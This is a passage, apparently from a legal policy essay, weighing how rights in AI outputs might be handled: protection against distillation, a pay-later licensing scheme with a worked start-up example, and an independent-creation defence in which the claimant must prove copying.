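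The exception would also remove protection against distillation, and that protection might encourage spending on new models. Lawmakers could try to preserve both access and the incentive to invest by letting anyone train on outputs and requiring payment later. Senftleben proposes a similar scheme for human authors, in which developers pay when they bring finished AI systems to market. If the start-up in the example owed €40,000 from its €400,000, it would still enter the market, and Apex could not refuse permission. But someone would have to set the rate and work out whose outputs had contributed to the model, and too high a fee would keep small firms out just as a refusal would.

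A defence of independent creation would deal with most of the danger from mass generation, because anyone who had produced a similar output without copying could use it, as under ordinary copyright. The defence would do little to help a small firm that had to prove it had not copied, so the claimant should have to prove copying. Similarity alone would be weak evidence, since two users can get nearly the same words by chance.
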